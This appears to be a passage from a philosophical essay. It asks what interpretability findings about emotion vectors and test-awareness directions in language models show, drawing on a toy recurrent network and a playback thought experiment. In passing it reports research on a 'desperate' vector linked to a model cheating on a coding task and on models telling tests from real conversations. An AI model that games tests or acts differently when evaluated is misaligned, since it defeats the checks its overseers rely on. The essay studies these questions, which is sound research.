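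People who interpret activity patterns can accept much of this. Of Harding's three tests (information, use and the possibility of error), "desperate" does well on the first two, and related vectors provide some evidence for the third. When the researchers added "blissful" while the model processed text about an activity, the model ranked that activity higher, as though it were more pleasant. The evidence for test awareness is less complete. The Sonnet 4.5 features pass the test of use if the change in behaviour came from losing information about being tested, and Heidari and colleagues' direction has not yet passed the test of error.

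Followers of Skarda and Freeman would reject the question of what these patterns stand for. They might still call a system distressed if its whole activity entered a state that persisted, recovered from small disturbances and shaped what came next, as the aggressive state in the mouse hypothalamus appeared to do. The "desperate" vector meets part of this standard. Its activity rose as attempts at the coding task failed, and fell when the cheating solution passed. The activity of emotion vectors just before a reply also predicted their average activity over the next 20 tokens, with a correlation of 0.87. But none of these studies pushed a model out of such a state to see whether it returned.

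People who hold that the dynamics create the patterns think a name should describe a pattern's role in the process. By that standard, "desperation" is a reasonable name for a state that grows stronger when the model meets obstacles, makes shortcuts more likely and fades when the model succeeds. Anthropic's rule for Mythos 5.2 comes close to this standard because it requires a link from the state to a choice. A readout that separates benchmarks from conversations but predicts little else would not qualify.

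Those who favour interpreting the weights would want to see the components that detect signs of a test and the ones that turn this detection into different behaviour. Nobody has identified these components for these claims, and parameter decomposition has so far fully covered only much smaller language models. Checkpoints from several stages of training, which the developers of the Olmo models released, provide some evidence. Heidari and colleagues could already tell tests from conversations in these models before any fine-tuning, and steering became more effective with each later stage. The model may therefore have learned the distinction from ordinary text, while later training connected it more strongly to what the model writes.

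### The same vector in another network

Suppose someone copies an activation vector from one network into another. The two-unit network settled at (0.96, −0.96) after a positive input, and a lamp lit whenever u was greater than v. A second network has the sign of every connection between the units reversed:

u_t = tanh(v_(t−1) − u_(t−1) + x_t)

v_t = tanh(u_(t−1) − v_(t−1))

Starting from (0.96, −0.96) with no further input, the first network stays there and its lamp remains on. The second network alternates between (0.96, −0.96) and (−0.96, 0.96), so its lamp blinks. The vector (0.96, −0.96) also carries different information about past input in the two networks. If each network has received a single input, the vector shows that the first network's input was positive. The second network's input could have been positive an even number of steps ago or negative an odd number of steps ago.

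Playing back recorded values removes the computation altogether. Suppose someone stores the values of u and v from two runs of the first network, one with a positive input and one with a negative, and a switch plays back whichever list matches the sign of the new input. The lamp behaves exactly as it did before. The playback also passes Harding's tests, because the values indicate the sign of the input, the lamp depends on them, and playing the wrong list produces an error.

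Like the real network, the playback recovers from small disturbances. A large enough push moves the real network permanently to its other attractor, but the playback still recovers one step later, because its next state is read from storage and doesn't depend on the current one.

Anyone who identifies a state with its vector must say the same state is present in all three cases, even though the second network's vector carries different information. Someone who relies on Harding's tests can reject the second network's vector but must accept the playback, so a set of recordings could represent things as well as a network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi face a similar problem with explanations. They judge an explanation of a network by how closely its intermediate activations match the network's own, and a complete recording would match perfectly. They can exclude the recording because they also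 expect explanations to compress regularities, which a list of stored values does not do. But compression belongs to a description of how the patterns arise, so this answer makes the patterns less independent of the process that produces them.

On Skarda and Freeman's view, the playback has no state of the relevant kind, and the copied vector is only a starting point for what the second network does next. But an undisturbed network and its recording pass through identical values, so they differ only in what would have happened if they had been disturbed. This may be acceptable, since a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. Language models pose a harder problem, because they usually reuse stored vectors from earlier tokens. If replayed vectors can't contribute to a state, then a model might be in a state when it recalculates them but not when it reuses them, even if it writes the same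 text. A defender could reply that the newest token still requires new computation, but would then have to say how much of the process must be new.

If a pattern's role determines what state it is, whether a copy is the same state depends on the network around it. A recorded vector written into a working network can have its usual effects from then on. Steering with "desperate" is much like this, because the vector comes from stories about other characters and then affects the model's behavior in a new situation. Fine-tuning slightly changes a pattern's role, but this view gives no criterion for how large a change would make it a different state.

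Someone who starts from the weights can say that the copy is the same state only if the second network has the same mechanism for using it, and that a playback has no mechanism. That requires a standard for when two mechanisms are the same, because networks with different weights can compute the same function. A more basic limitation is that the weights are identical in a calm conversation and a desperate one, so they can show that a model is capable of a state but not that it is in that state now.

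### Passing patterns and lasting conditions

If a pattern's meaning depends on its network, a readout may stop working when training changes the network, just as odour classifiers failed when the patterns in mice drifted. Heidari and colleagues compared their direction before and after the first stage of fine-tuning and found a cosine similarity of 0.72 in the smaller Olmo model and 0.83 in the larger one. A cosine of 0.72 is a close match in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the old direction accounts for only about half of the new one's squared length (0.72² ≈ 0.52). The directions from later stages were almost identical to one another, with cosines of at least 0.998. A new readout may therefore be needed after some kinds of training but not others.

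Sofroniew and colleagues used the same emotion vectors on Sonnet 4.5 before and after fine-tuning. They found more activity for the "brooding" and "gloomy" vectors afterwards and less for "playful". This comparison assumes that the vectors kept their meaning after fine-tuning. The researchers state this assumption and support it with other observations.

A readout can also fail on new data from the same model. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to find a speaker's lasting emotion even when the speaker hid it or talked about something else. On new examples from four of its five kinds of scenario, the probe picked the correct emotion from 15 options 71% to 83% of the time. But on ordinary documents, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so the high scores probably came from peculiarities of the constructed dialogues.

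That probe was meant to distinguish a lasting condition from a passing pattern, which a single measurement cannot do. The "desperate" vector might be equally active at one token because a character in a novel is desperate or because the model has failed at a task 20 times. The emotion vectors mostly followed whatever mattered for the next few words, but earlier context could still affect them. In two versions of a message, a user said their marriage had been going well or badly, then described an anniversary party in identical words. The "happy" vector differed only slightly between the versions during most of the description, but the difference became large again just before the model's reply.

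Sofroniew and colleagues suggest two possibilities. The model may recover an emotion through attention when it becomes relevant, without keeping it active in between, or it may maintain a lasting pattern that linear probes cannot detect. To distinguish these, a researcher could block attention to the earlier emotional passage and see whether the emotion's pattern still returned. If it did not, the lasting part would be the stored information and the model's ability to use it.

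Stored information that a model can retrieve may be enough to say that it "knows" or "believes" something, since people have most of their beliefs without thinking about them. It is less clearly enough for "is distressed", which normally describes how someone is at the moment. Sofroniew and colleagues caution that persistence may be the wrong standard for a transformer, whose architecture lets it look up past information when needed.

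Failing to find a pattern is weak evidence that it is absent. In Nemotron, the largest of Heidari and colleagues' models, the readout for distinguishing tests from conversations was near chance at the last token of the prompt in all but the earliest layers. Averaging over all the tokens revealed the distinction in the middle layers as well. A researcher who had checked those layers only at the last token would have concluded that the distinction was absent there. Such mistakes matter more as models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning, a trend described in the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).
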